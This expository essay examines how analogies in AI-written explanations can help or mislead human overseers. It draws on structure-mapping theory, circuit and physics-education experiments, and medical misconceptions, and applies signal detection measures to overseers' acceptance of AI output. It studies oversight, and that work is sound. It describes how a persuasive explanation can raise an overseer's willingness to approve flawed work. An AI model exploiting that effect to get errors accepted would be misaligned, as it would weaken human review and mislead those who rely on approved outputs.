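# Whether familiar analogies in AI explanations help or mislead human overseers

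## What an overseer needs from an explanation, and how an analogy works

An analogy explains one thing by comparing it to another whose parts are related in the same way. Physics teachers compare an electric circuit with water in pipes, and AI systems use similar comparisons to explain code, statistics or diagnoses to people outside the field. Some of these people are overseers, who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. A familiar comparison could help an overseer understand what the AI has done well enough to spot a mistake, but it could also make them feel they understand when they have missed one. Researchers have rarely tested analogies on overseers. Most of the evidence comes from science teaching, medical education, reading experiments and risk communication, so applying it to oversight requires extrapolation.

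### A cache explained as a desk

A reviewer at an online shop, for example, might have to decide whether to approve a software change written by an AI. The shop's website looks up prices in a central database, and the lookups have become slow. The change adds a cache, a small, fast store that holds copies of the data the program requests most. The reviewer has never worked with a cache. In a note with the change, the AI explains that a cache is like keeping the files you use most on your desk instead of in the archive.

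The familiar thing, here the office, is the base of the analogy. The unfamiliar thing, the cache, is the target. A mapping states which part of the base corresponds to which part of the target. The AI's one sentence leaves the reviewer to work out most of the mapping, which in full looks like this:

| In the office (base) | In the shop's software (target) | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The archive | The central database | Yes |
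| The desk | The cache | Yes |
| The files you use most | The prices customers look up most | Yes |
| A walk to the archive | A query to the database | Yes |
| Limited room on the desk | Limited memory in the cache | Yes: when either is full, something has to go |
| Taking a file out of the archive | Copying a price out of the database | No: the file moves, but the original price stays where it was |

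The reviewer can now use the base to draw conclusions about the target. These analogical inferences may be true or false. For example, files on the desk are quicker to reach than files in the archive, so cached prices should be quicker to fetch than prices in the database. This inference is true, and the faster fetching is the reason for the change.

A reviewer may just as naturally, and just as wrongly, infer that the cache and the database cannot disagree. When a clerk takes a file from the archive to the desk, there is still only one file, so the desk and the archive cannot hold different versions. A cached price, however, is a second copy. If the shop lowers a price in the database from 40 euros to 30, the cache may go on supplying 40 until something deletes or refreshes the copy. The reviewer therefore most needs to check the code that refreshes the copies, and whether it runs every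 time a price changes, but reasoning from the desk gives no cause to look for such code. The reviewer draws the false conclusion from ordinary knowledge of offices, without the AI having stated it.

### Structure-mapping theory

Both inferences come from the same mental process, and the best-known account of it is structure-mapping theory. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) started from the observation that a good analogy does not need many shared features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to provide power, and it makes no difference whether both are cylindrical.

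Her theory treats knowledge as a set of objects and statements about them. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as LARGE(x). A relation links two or more objects, such as COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)]. To interpret "a T is like a B", the hearer pairs objects b₁, b₂ and so on in the base with objects t₁, t₂ and so on in the target, and then carries statements across by substitution:

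R(bᵢ, bⱼ) → R(tᵢ, tⱼ)

Someone who hears an analogy tries to keep the relations between the things in it and ignores their individual attributes. For example, a person told that the atom is like the solar system doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

Hearers don't carry over every relation either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but hearers apply only the difference in mass to the nucleus and its electrons. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, which she calls the systematicity principle. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another, so that a weaker attraction, for instance, means a greater distance. Temperature is not part of that system. Here the two systems also share a mathematical form. Gravitational force varies as mm′/R² and electrical attraction as qq′/R², with charges in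 place of masses (Gentner and Gentner, 1983, *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*).

Gentner's early evidence fits the preference for relations. When people wrote down their interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations. They also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information. This is evidence of what people take from an analogy, but not of whether they discard the parts that are false.

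The theory also explains where new claims come from. According to Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025), people project a fact from the base onto the target as a candidate inference if it connects to the shared system and has no counterpart yet in the target. In the office, because the file moves, the desk and the archive hold no conflicting versions. This causal chain depends on the same act of fetching that makes the analogy work, so by the systematicity principle it is a strong candidate to carry over, much stronger than the colour of the desk.

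Gentner deliberately left truth out of this stage of the theory, because if hearers could carry over only what they already found plausible, an analogy could never tell them anything new. The hearer then checks whether the inference is structurally consistent, whether it contradicts anything already known about the target and, if there is a goal, whether it is relevant to that goal. An engineer who has worked with caches immediately rejects the single-file inference because it contradicts what they know, but the reviewer for whom the AI wrote the comparison has no such knowledge to check it against.

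Structural consistency offers some protection because it requires one-to-one matches. Here that requirement fails, since after the fetch the office contains one file and the software contains two prices. Gentner notes that such differences tend to stand out once a person has lined up the two situations. But the reviewer can line them up only if they know that the original price stays in the database, and the AI's sentence omits this.

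Gentner and Gentner studied students reasoning about electric circuits to test whether people use the base to reason or only borrow words from it.

The same note could have used an example, a simplification or a metaphor instead of an analogy. "Your browser keeps a copy of this site's logo" is an example, a real case of caching, and that copy can go out of date like any other. Examples mislead mostly when they are unusual. "A cache stores copies of data that the program often needs" is a simplification. It leaves out detail but describes the target directly, without bringing in facts from an office. On the point that matters here, it would have served the reviewer better because it contains the word "copies". Metaphor is a looser term. Gentner points out that many metaphors are relational, and so are effectively analogies, while others convey a single attribute, as when someone calls a tall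 woman a giraffe. Programmers call an outdated copy "stale", a metaphor that conveys little beyond age.

### Supervising work that a person cannot fully check

The reviewer's position is one case of a general problem, which is how people can supervise AI work that they could not fully check unaided. Methods meant to make this possible are called scalable oversight. Researchers have defined scalable oversight in terms of both scarce human attention and ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses the second sense, in which the aim is a protocol that lets a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that attention will run short before ability does. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code, and they hold that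 approval without comprehension is meaningless. Several of the proposed methods rely on explanations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that in debate, where AI systems argue for and against a claim, the human judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. An analogy is one of the quickest explanatory aids to use, because a reviewer can read one in seconds.

### What an explanation can change

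"Did the analogy help the reviewer?" can mean several things, and researchers measure them separately.

Comprehension is what a person can work out about the target, and researchers usually measure it with a test. What the test measures depends on its questions. In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, Wiley, George and Griffin (2025) gave students a textbook passage on the climate pattern El Niño and then asked what weather is best for anchovies. The passage never mentions anchovies, so students had to combine its information about water temperature, air pressure and currents. If a test asked only whether caches are fast, a reviewer could get full marks from the desk analogy alone. A question comparable to the one about anchovies would be: "The shop lowers a price at noon. What might a customer see a minute later?"

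A judgement of understanding is a person's estimate of how well they have understood something. Wiley and colleagues measured this by asking students, after each passage, how many of five questions they expected to get right. Overconfidence is the predicted score minus the actual score. Students who read plain text and drew no sketches predicted 54% on average and scored 41%.

Relative accuracy is the correlation, within one person, between judgements of understanding and test scores across topics. It shows whether people know which topics they have understood better than others. Suppose the reviewer reads three explanations, with a five-question test on each:

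| Topic | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | 4 | 2 |
| Encryption | 3 | 3 |
| Search | 2 | 4 |

The predictions and the scores both average 3, so overconfidence is zero. Yet the correlation is −1, and a reviewer who used these judgements to decide what to reread would skip the topic that needed it most. Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, describe the same problem within a single test, where a student predicts 85% and scores 85% but was confident about the items they got wrong and doubtful about the ones they got right. Relative accuracy is generally poor. Wiley and colleagues cite an average correlation of about 0.27 for adult readers. The correlation also can't be calculated for someone who gives every topic the same rating, so an explanation that left a reviewer equally sure of everything would exclude that reviewer from the statistic.

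Appropriate reliance means that the overseer follows the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and adds that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) uses a slightly different standard, under which people should rely on the system where it is more accurate than they are.

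In many experiments, participants answer first, see the AI's advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements between person and AI in these experiments into four outcomes, according to which of the two was right and whether the person switched. Code reviewers seldom have a first answer of their own, so the acceptance gap is a simpler measure for that kind of work. It is the rate at which an overseer accepts right outputs minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. A perfect overseer scores 100 points. Someone who approves everything scores zero, as does someone who tosses a coin, on average.

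### One hundred outputs, with and without the analogy

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. An overseer reviews 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without analogies and then with them.

| | Without the analogy | With the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
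| Acceptance rate, right outputs | 75% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate, wrong outputs | 40% | 70% |
| Acceptance gap | 35 points | 20 points |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 12% | 16% |

Correct decisions include justified rejections, so the total rises from 72 (60 + 12) without the analogy to 78 (72 + 6) with it. An experimenter who counted correct decisions would report that the analogy helped, while one who looked at the acceptance gap would report harm. The people who have to use the accepted outputs would also report harm, because the share that is wrong rises from 8 of 68 (12%) to 14 of 86 (16%).

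The total rises because 80 of the 100 outputs are right. The overseer accepts more right and wrong outputs with the analogy, but most of the extra acceptances are correct. Someone who approved all 100 outputs unread would make 80 correct decisions, more than the overseer makes in either condition. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a formal model of advice-taking to make the same point, that a general tendency to accept an AI's advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. At these acceptance rates, the analogy raises the total only if more than two-thirds of the outputs are right. If only 50 in 100 were right, the analogy would lower the number of correct decisions from 67.5 to 60.

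Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that may have changed in this overseer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for oversight, on the grounds that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. In the words of Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sensitivity is "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer", while the criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them. With H for the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, F for the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects, and z for the conversion of a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

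d′ = z(H) − z(F)  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Without the analogy, H is 0.60 and F is 0.25, so d′ is 0.93 and c is 0.21. With it, H is 0.30 and F is 0.10, so d′ is 0.76 and c is 0.90. The overseer has become somewhat worse at telling good work from bad and much less willing to reject anything. If only c had changed, with d′ still at 0.93, the acceptance gap would still have shrunk, to about 24 points. A falling gap therefore does not prove that an explanation has made overseers worse at telling good work from bad, because it may instead have made them more willing to accept work.

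*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that this can happen to real people. In its experiment, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But participants who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence than the unaided group to declare a theme present, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their threshold for saying so was no steadier. Because the task was a word puzzle and the explanations were not analogies, the finding gives us only a reason to measure both sensitivity and threshold in the reviewer. The threshold can also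 shift towards rejection. When Chen and colleagues gave AI overseers, rather than people, longer accounts of how another model had reached its answer, the most susceptible of them went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to 96%.

Where the line should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the invented case, the analogy leads the overseer to make 12 fewer needless rejections but miss 6 more errors. This reduces total harm only if a missed error does less than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. If a needless rejection counts as 1 unit of harm, the total falls from 28 to 22 when a missed error also counts as 1, but rises from 60 to 78 when a missed error counts as 5.

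*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for the best threshold. Leaving aside any separate reward for correct decisions, it comes to:

β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

The overseer should reject an output when the signs of trouble in it are at least β* times as likely in wrong work as in right work. With 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, β* is 4 if a missed error and a needless rejection are equally bad, and 1 if a missed error is four times as bad. The analogy raises the invented overseer's threshold from about 1.2 to about 2.0, which is closer to β* in the first case and further from it in the second. For a shop where an out-of-date price means a small refund, the desk analogy might be worth using even if it leads to a few more bad approvals. If the cache held patients'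 drug allergies, the 78 correct decisions with the analogy would be a worse result than the 72 without it.

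## Electricity taught as flowing water or as a moving crowd

A reviewer who concludes from the desk analogy that a cache can never disagree with its database has used the analogy to reason. Other people may only borrow an analogy's words. They say that electricity "flows" or that a resistor "blocks" it, and mean no more by this than a programmer means by "stale". If overseers only borrowed words, an analogy might make an explanation easier to read, but it could hardly lead them to a conclusion, true or false. Gentner and Gentner ran two experiments to find out which happens. Under their Generative Analogy hypothesis, people work out facts about the target from the base. Under their Surface Terminology hypothesis, people reach their conclusions some other way, and the base only supplies vocabulary.

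To separate the two, they needed questions that nobody could answer by matching words, so they asked what happens to the current in a simple circuit when you add a second battery or resistor. People commonly picture electricity as water in pipes or as a crowd moving through passages, and each picture makes some of these questions easier than others.

### Four circuits and two analogies

Current is the amount of charge that passes a point each second. A battery supplies the voltage that drives the current, and a resistor hinders it. Ohm's law relates the three:

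I = V / R

A 6-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor gives a current of 2 amperes. A second component can be added in series, with both on a single path, or in parallel, with each on its own branch and the branches joining up again.

Two of these batteries in series supply 12 volts, so the current doubles to 4 amperes. In parallel they still supply 6 volts, and the current stays at 2 amperes, although the pair will last longer. Two resistors in series add up to 6 ohms and halve the current to 1 ampere. In parallel, each resistor has the full 6 volts across it and carries 2 amperes, so the battery delivers 4 amperes.

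Beginners often start from a simpler rule: more force gives more flow, and more drag gives less. The rule works for both series circuits but fails for both parallel ones. To get the parallel circuits right, a beginner needs a better model, which an analogy might provide.

| Second component | Correct current | Reasoning from water | Reasoning from a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 A | – | – |
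| Battery in series | 4 A | More: one tank on top of another doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure | More: the crowd gets a harder push |
| Battery in parallel | 2 A | The same: tanks side by side have the same water level as one tank | Unclear: nothing in a crowd corresponds well to a battery |
| Resistor in series | 1 A | Less: the water has to get through two narrow pipes | Less: everyone has to get through two gates |
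| Resistor in parallel | 4 A | Often "less", which is wrong: two narrow pipes look like two obstacles | More: two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

Gentner and Gentner therefore expected people who thought of electricity as flowing water to do better on batteries than on resistors, and people who thought of it as a moving crowd to do better on resistors.

The wrong answer in the water column comes from how people apply the analogy, not from the analogy itself. Two narrow pipes side by side let through more water than one, but people tend to miss this because they see a narrow pipe as an obstacle, whereas they see a gate as a way through. In an interview, one participant pictured the parallel resistors as a pipe that splits and rejoins, and decided that "you should not get as much current". When the experimenter suggested a crowd, the participant put two gates side by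 side, saw that twice as many people could get through, and correctly concluded that the resistance would be half as great.

### Students who already had an analogy

The first experiment tested this pattern on 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics. For each of the four circuits, they circled whether the current would be greater than, equal to or less than the current in the simple circuit. After answering for all four, they described how they thought about electricity and marked, for each circuit, whether they had pictured a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. Finally, they answered questions about water tanks.

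Gentner and Gentner analysed only the students who reported the same picture for all four circuits. Those who pictured a fluid also had to answer the two questions about water correctly. This left seven students with a fluid model and eight with a moving-crowd model. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did better on resistors, particularly in parallel, than on batteries. No other effect was significant, so the students' choice of analogy seems to have affected which questions they got wrong more than how many.

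The statistical evidence is weaker than the chapter suggests. The chapter reports the interaction between model and component as F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05, but the critical value for those degrees of freedom is 4.67, and 4.53 corresponds to a p of about .053. Gentner and Gentner's 1982 technical report contains the same figures, so typesetting the chapter did not cause the discrepancy. Such a small difference matters little in itself, and because they had predicted the direction of the effect, a one-sided test would be defensible and would give a p of about .027.

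The selection of students is a bigger problem. The analysis excludes more than half of the 36 students, and the chapter does not report how those with inconsistent models performed. *Generative Analogies as Mental Models* (Gentner, 1981), an earlier account of the experiment, reports nine students in the fluid group and seven in the crowd group, while the chapter reports seven and eight. With groups this small, one or two borderline students can determine whether a result is significant.

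The students also chose their own analogies and named them after answering. A student who solved the parallel-resistor problem another way might have realised afterwards that a crowd fitted the answer. Only an experiment that assigns people an analogy can rule this out.

### Students who were taught one

In the second experiment, 18 students with little or no knowledge of electronics read a short introduction to electricity that included Ohm's law and one of three models. In two of the models, electricity was water, and the battery was either a pump or a reservoir. In the third, electricity was a crowd of mice running down a corridor, resistors were gates, and the battery was a loudspeaker shouting encouragement. An experimenter's error made the groups unequal, with seven students learning about mice, six about pumps and five about reservoirs. Every student had to solve at least four of five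 simple Ohm's law problems before moving on to the four circuits.

The crowd group was expected to do best on parallel resistors, and on the main measure it did, scoring .93 for current against .63 for the two water groups together. But this measure counts "greater than or equal to" as correct, although the current in that circuit is greater, not equal. In a separate task, the students marked the size of the current on a scale, and Gentner and Gentner counted only answers that put it higher. The crowd group scored .71, the pump group .50 and the reservoir group .40, but these differences were not significant.

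The statistical significance of the main result also depends on counting each answer separately. The proportions appear to be based on two answers from each student, 13 of 14 in the crowd group and 14 of 22 in the water groups. A chi-square test on those 36 answers gives 3.90, just above the significance threshold of 3.84, but the test treats them as if they came from 36 different people. The voltage result is somewhat firmer. Two parallel resistors have the same voltage across them as a single one, and the crowd group gave this answer .86 of the time, compared with .42 for the pump group and .50 for the reservoir group.

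The prediction failed for batteries. Students who had learned about reservoirs should have seen that two tanks side by side produce no more pressure than one. But when asked about the voltage of two parallel batteries, they were right .40 of the time, compared with .64 for the crowd group and .33 for the pump group. None of these differences was significant. When the students marked voltages on a scale, the crowd group scored .86, significantly better than the other groups, even though a crowd has no good counterpart to a battery.

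The reservoir group also did badly on resistors in series, where the simple rule should have been enough. Two resistors in series let through less current than one, yet only 10% of the group's answers were correct, compared with 58% in the pump group.

### A familiar base that people did not understand

The result for batteries puzzled Gentner and Gentner, so they looked at what the students knew about the familiar systems used in the analogies. They had asked the same kinds of questions about tanks, pumps and mice as about circuits. On rate of flow, the reservoir group scored .35, the pump group .42 and the crowd group .32. If these questions offered the same three choices as the circuit questions, a student who guessed would have scored about .33.

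These students had used taps all their lives but didn't know how water behaves when the arrangement of tanks or pipes changes. In later interviews, college-educated people described water as leaving the source strong and fast, weakening as it went through the pipes, and weakening sharply at a narrow section. In fact, when water flows steadily through a single pipe, the same amount passes every point each second. People made the corresponding mistake about electricity, thinking that a resistor uses up some of the current. They also treated pressure, speed and rate of flow as one general "strength", much as beginners confuse voltage with current.

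A base can therefore be familiar without being understood. People are familiar with something when they recognise it and know how to use it, but to draw true conclusions from it, they need to know how its parts affect one another. Most people have used a thermostat, for example, but many turn it up to 30 degrees in a cold room in the hope of heating the room faster, although an ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on and off. If an AI explained an automatic control system by comparing it to a thermostat, an overseer who believes that a higher setting heats a room faster could draw a false conclusion about the system, even if the AI's mapping was faultless.

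In the cache example, most reviewers understand what happens when a clerk takes a file out of an archive, but they go wrong because a cache works differently. Here the water and the circuit do match, and the students went wrong because they misunderstood how water behaves. Telling an overseer where the analogy breaks down would therefore help with the cache but not with the circuit.

Gentner and Gentner argued that the failure on batteries did not count against their hypothesis, because people cannot carry over a distinction they have not grasped in the base. That is fair, but the failure does not support the hypothesis either. The crowd group fits this explanation poorly, since it did no better than the others on questions about the base but did best on parallel resistors and, in one task, on parallel batteries. The base scores concern flow and some of the circuit scores concern voltage,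 so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, some of these students may have reached their answers without much help from the analogy.

Gentner and Gentner also suspected that a page of explanation was too little. Some students may have read about reservoirs and kept their old way of thinking about electricity. An overseer who reads a one-sentence analogy has even less reason to adopt it, so they could miss its benefits but also avoid its false implications.

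The two experiments give reasonable but not strong evidence that people sometimes reason from a base. They cannot show whether an analogy is better than none, because every student in the second experiment learned one. Testing that would have required a fourth group taught only Ohm's law. The students also didn't estimate their own scores, so we can't tell whether those who misunderstood water were less sure of their answers. Gentner considered structure-mapping theory neutral on whether analogies do good or harm, since the same process produces correct conclusions about resistors and incorrect ones about batteries.

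### Bridging analogies

Physics teachers face a further difficulty when a pupil understands the base but does not believe that the target works the same way. In a well-known example from Newtonian mechanics, a table pushes up on a book as hard as the book pushes down. Many pupils reject this because they see the table as a rigid object that merely gets in the way. The same pupils readily agree that a spring pushes back against the hand that presses it, which makes the spring a good base. But if the teacher just says that the table is like a spring, many pupils will disagree.

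A bridging analogy is an intermediate case that resembles both the familiar case and the one being taught. The teacher might move from the hand on the spring to a book on thick foam, then to a book on a thin board that visibly bends, and finally to the book on the table. At each step, the pupil has to accept only a small difference. A pupil who agrees that the thin board pushes up must explain why a thicker board, which bends too little to see, would not. The steps also draw attention to what the cases have in common, which is that an object bends a little under a load and pushes back.

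Brown and Clement (1989) examined the method through case studies of individual tutoring in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*. They concluded that a pupil needs a starting example that they already understand correctly, and that a tutor may have to connect it to the target explicitly and in conversation. They also thought that pupils who changed their minds had come to picture the table itself as made of slightly springy material, an idea a pupil can go on using after forgetting the comparison with a spring.

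Case studies can show how a pupil comes to change their mind, but not how often this would happen in a class or whether a plain explanation would have worked as well. The conversation may be the important feature for oversight, because a tutor who asks at each step whether the pupil accepts it learns where the pupil stops agreeing. An AI that attaches a single comparison to a piece of work does not ask the overseer this, so it does not learn where the overseer stops agreeing.

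### Strings, sound and electromagnetic waves

Small experiments on circuits don't show whether an analogy also influences students in an ordinary course. Electromagnetic waves, such as light and radio, are a useful test because nobody can see what is waving. Teachers can compare them with waves on a string or with sound.

A wave on a string and a sound wave lead students to different inferences about light. A wave on a string runs along a single line, and its crests are places where the string has moved up. A student who reasons from it may take the wavy curve in a textbook for the path of the light and conclude that a detector just above the curve would receive nothing. Sound fills a room, so a student who reasons from sound is more likely to expect a signal there too. But sound is misleading in other ways. It needs air, while light can cross empty space, and the air vibrates along the direction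 the sound travels, while the fields in a light wave vibrate at right angles to its direction of travel.

*Use of analogy in learning physics* (Podolefsky and Finkelstein, 2006) compared two analogies for electromagnetic waves in a large introductory college course. Students carried over features of strings or of sound to the waves, depending on which analogy they had learned. Gentner and Gentner had looked for the same pattern, but this study found it in a more natural setting, with analogies that the instructors had assigned. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Analogical scaffolding and the learning of abstract ideas in physics* (2007), varied the drawings that went with the analogies. Students who saw concrete and abstract drawings together reasoned better about the waves than students who saw only abstract ones. The words of an analogy, which are usually all an overseer gets, may therefore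 not be enough for a learner to find the right mapping.

### An air-pressure model in 36 school classes

To avoid the problem that had spoiled the experiment with reservoirs, Burde and Wilhelm, two German researchers in physics education, looked for a base that pupils would understand and chose air. *Ergebnisse einer empirischen Studie zum Elektronengasmodell* (Burde and Wilhelm, 2017) explains why water in a closed circuit is a poor choice. Pupils think water cannot be squeezed, and water looks the same at high and low pressure, so they cannot picture the difference. With air, they can imagine the particles packed more closely together, and they know from bicycle tyres and air mattresses that compressed air pushes outwards and escapes when it can.

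The lessons build the analogy in stages. Pupils first learn that air flows from higher to lower pressure, and that the flow depends on the difference. They then blow through a scarf or a sleeve and notice that more layers of cloth let less air through, which introduces resistance. The teacher then turns to the circuit and describes the electrons in a wire as a kind of gas, which the battery pumps from one side of the circuit to the other. This produces high "electric pressure" on one side and low pressure on the other, and voltage is the difference. Diagrams show the pressure first by how densely dots are packed, and later by colour.

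Physicists might object that electrons in a wire do not bunch up like air in a tyre, since the density of the electrons that carry the current is practically constant. Burde and Wilhelm reply that small surplus charges do build up on the surface of the wires and at the ends of resistors, and that the model replaces these with an average density for each stretch of wire. They accepted an inaccuracy that was unlikely to cause beginners trouble so that pupils could picture voltage, which they find especially hard.

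They tested the lessons in the 2015/16 school year with 790 pupils in 36 classes at academic secondary schools around Frankfurt. Nineteen classes used the air-pressure model and 17 had conventional lessons. Both groups spent about 24 lessons on electricity, which none of the classes had studied before. Pupils had to give an answer and a reason for each of the test's 26 items. An item counted only if both were right, so pupils got no credit for a correct answer based on a misconception.

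| | Air-pressure lessons | Conventional lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 19 | 17 |
| Pupils | 433 | 357 |
| Teachers | 14 | 11 |
| Items correct before the lessons (of 26) | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Items correct after the lessons | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Gain | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Gain after matching on the first test | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Pupils in the air-pressure classes gained almost twice as much. Burde and Wilhelm (2020), in *Teaching electric circuits with a focus on potential differences*, reported an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, which is large for a change in teaching. The test also covered 11 common misconceptions. Eight were significantly weaker in the air-pressure group, and the other three did not differ. Pupils made particular progress in overcoming the idea that a circuit uses up current, an error Gentner and Gentner had also found in their interviews.

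Because the researchers did not assign classes at random, the air-pressure group began with an advantage of 1.2 items. To correct for this, they removed the weakest starters from the conventional classes and the strongest from the air-pressure classes until both groups averaged 5.6 on the first test. This method is flawed because a pupil from a stronger group who happens to score low will tend to do better next time, whatever the lessons are like. That may be why matching widened the difference in gains from 3.2 items to 3.8, but it cannot explain the 3.2-item difference between the full groups.

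Pupils in one class share a teacher and learn from each other, so the 790 pupils' results are not independent. Burde and Wilhelm point out that the statistical tests they used in 2017 did not account for this and could make an effect look more certain than it is. If, for illustration, a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the 790 pupils would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. An effect of 0.94 would still be more than five times its standard error, so clustering of this kind is unlikely to explain the result.

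The analogy's share of the success is harder to determine. The air-pressure classes also had new worksheets and colour-coded diagrams, and they learned about voltage in a different order. Their teachers had reasons to make the lessons work. In a survey reported in *Das Elektronengasmodell aus Sicht der Lehrkräfte* (Burde and Wilhelm, 2018), 12 of the 14 said they had joined mainly out of curiosity about new approaches, and the other two had been unhappy with their old lessons. Twelve of the 14 had previously taught circuits using a closed loop of water as an analogy. If the teachers of the conventional classes did the same, the trial compared a carefully developed analogy with a more casual one and provides little evidence about teaching without any. *Evaluating and improving conceptual understanding of circuits in middle schools* (2019) describes a larger project in Germany and Austria,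 set up to study the new sequence of topics, lessons built around everyday contexts, and the two combined.

The trial is still the best evidence here that an analogy can be part of teaching that works. After about 24 lessons, with exercises and a teacher on hand, the average pupil in the more successful group gave a correct answer with a correct reason on half of the items. We should not expect an overseer who gets one sentence about air pressure to do as well.

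In the survey, nine of the 14 teachers said their pupils definitely understood air pressure, the base of the analogy, well enough for the lessons. Four said pupils had hardly any idea of it at first but picked it up quickly, in one case with the help of syringes, and one said pupils did not understand it well enough. These are teachers' impressions, without any accompanying test of how well pupils understood air pressure. But the lessons began by teaching air pressure, so pupils who did not understand it on the first day had a chance to learn about it before using it to think about voltage, a chance the students who read about reservoirs did not have.

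The teachers were less happy with the air-pressure explanation of series circuits, in which pupils had to follow how the pressure between two resistors settles after someone closes the switch. Eight thought most pupils would find this very hard without a second analogy, in which the current moves like a bicycle chain, with every link at the same speed. Half of the teachers found the chain clearly helpful. Three thought it unnecessary and said that pupils rejected or misunderstood it, and two wanted no other model alongside air pressure.

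The lessons used red for high electric pressure and blue for low, which puts red at the negative terminal, contrary to the usual convention in physics. One teacher reported accidentally swapping the colours in a test question and said that most of the pupils used them correctly anyway. These pupils had practised the mapping for weeks and knew it well enough not to follow their teacher's mistake, though this is a single anecdote about a simple convention.

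## Medical students and readers who kept an analogy's false implications

The German trial measured what beginners had learned by the end of a course on circuits. Medical students go on to build on what they learned as beginners, and an analogy that was good enough for the first lesson may get in the way of later ones. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, argued that this often happens. They accepted the use of analogies to introduce a subject, but argued that students who learn a complex concept through a single analogy tend to keep only the part the analogy covers, even if their teachers and textbooks have told them that the analogy is incomplete.

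### Blood vessels as household pipes

Teachers often compare blood vessels to plumbing to explain what opposes the flow of blood. Narrow vessels, like narrow pipes, resist flow more than wide ones. But household pipes are rigid and under steady pressure, while blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats. How strongly the circulation opposes flow therefore also depends on the stretchiness of the vessel walls and the effort of speeding up the blood at every beat.

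The students knew that blood vessels stretch, but they thought this mattered because stretching changes the vessel's width and so its resistance. They had treated an unfamiliar effect as the one effect that pipes have. They also tended to ignore the density of blood, which affects how hard the blood is to speed up, or to confuse it with viscosity, the property that makes honey flow slowly. Their courses had usually covered all of these factors.

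The students knew how the base and the target differed, but this was not enough because they did not work out what followed from the difference. Similarly, a reviewer in the cache example might know that the cache holds a copy of each price but never ask what happens to the copy when the price changes.

### Eight kinds of error

Spiro and colleagues distinguished eight ways in which an analogy can mislead, each with an example from medicine:

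| Kind of error | Comparison | What students get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They know of a difference but miss its consequences | Blood vessels as rigid pipes | They treat everything that opposes flow as resistance |
| The base lacks something important | Blood pressure as water pressure in a house | They leave out the acceleration of the blood at each beat |
| They add something that the target lacks | The whole heart as a single skeletal muscle fibre | They think that overfilling makes the heart pump less |
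| They copy an inconspicuous feature of the base | Heart muscle as skeletal muscle | They assume that heart muscle is always fully activated |
| The analogy describes appearances but not causes | A failing heart as a saggy balloon | They think that stretching made the heart fail |
| The analogy leaves out the relevant detail | Air sacs in the lung as soap bubbles | They cannot see why small sacs do not empty into large ones, which depends on the surface tension in their walls |
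| A technical term has an everyday meaning | The "compliance" of a vessel, meaning its stretchiness | They picture the vessel giving way or obeying orders |
| Loose wording suggests a false picture | Blood "draining" between heartbeats | They overlook the elastic artery walls, which keep pushing the blood along |

Several of these comparisons support the same mistaken account of heart failure. Stretching a single skeletal muscle fibre makes it pull harder up to a point, and then more weakly. The heart also pumps out more blood the fuller it is, until its output levels off, but in a living body further filling does not weaken it. Students who assume the heart weakens as the fibre does conclude that a failing heart has stretched too far, pumps less, collects more blood and so stretches further. Spiro and colleagues explain that the heart first weakens because the mechanisms that activate its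 muscle break down, and then enlarges in response.

Students mostly think of the comparison between the heart and a single fibre themselves. Filling resembles stretching, the two graphs have similar shapes, and an enlarged heart is a well-known sign of heart failure. The comparison also lets them avoid learning a second mechanism. Some physicians and popular medical textbooks made the same mistake, so training does not reliably protect people from a bad analogy in their own field. An expert overseer could apply a bad analogy to an AI's work even if the AI had explained it without any analogy.

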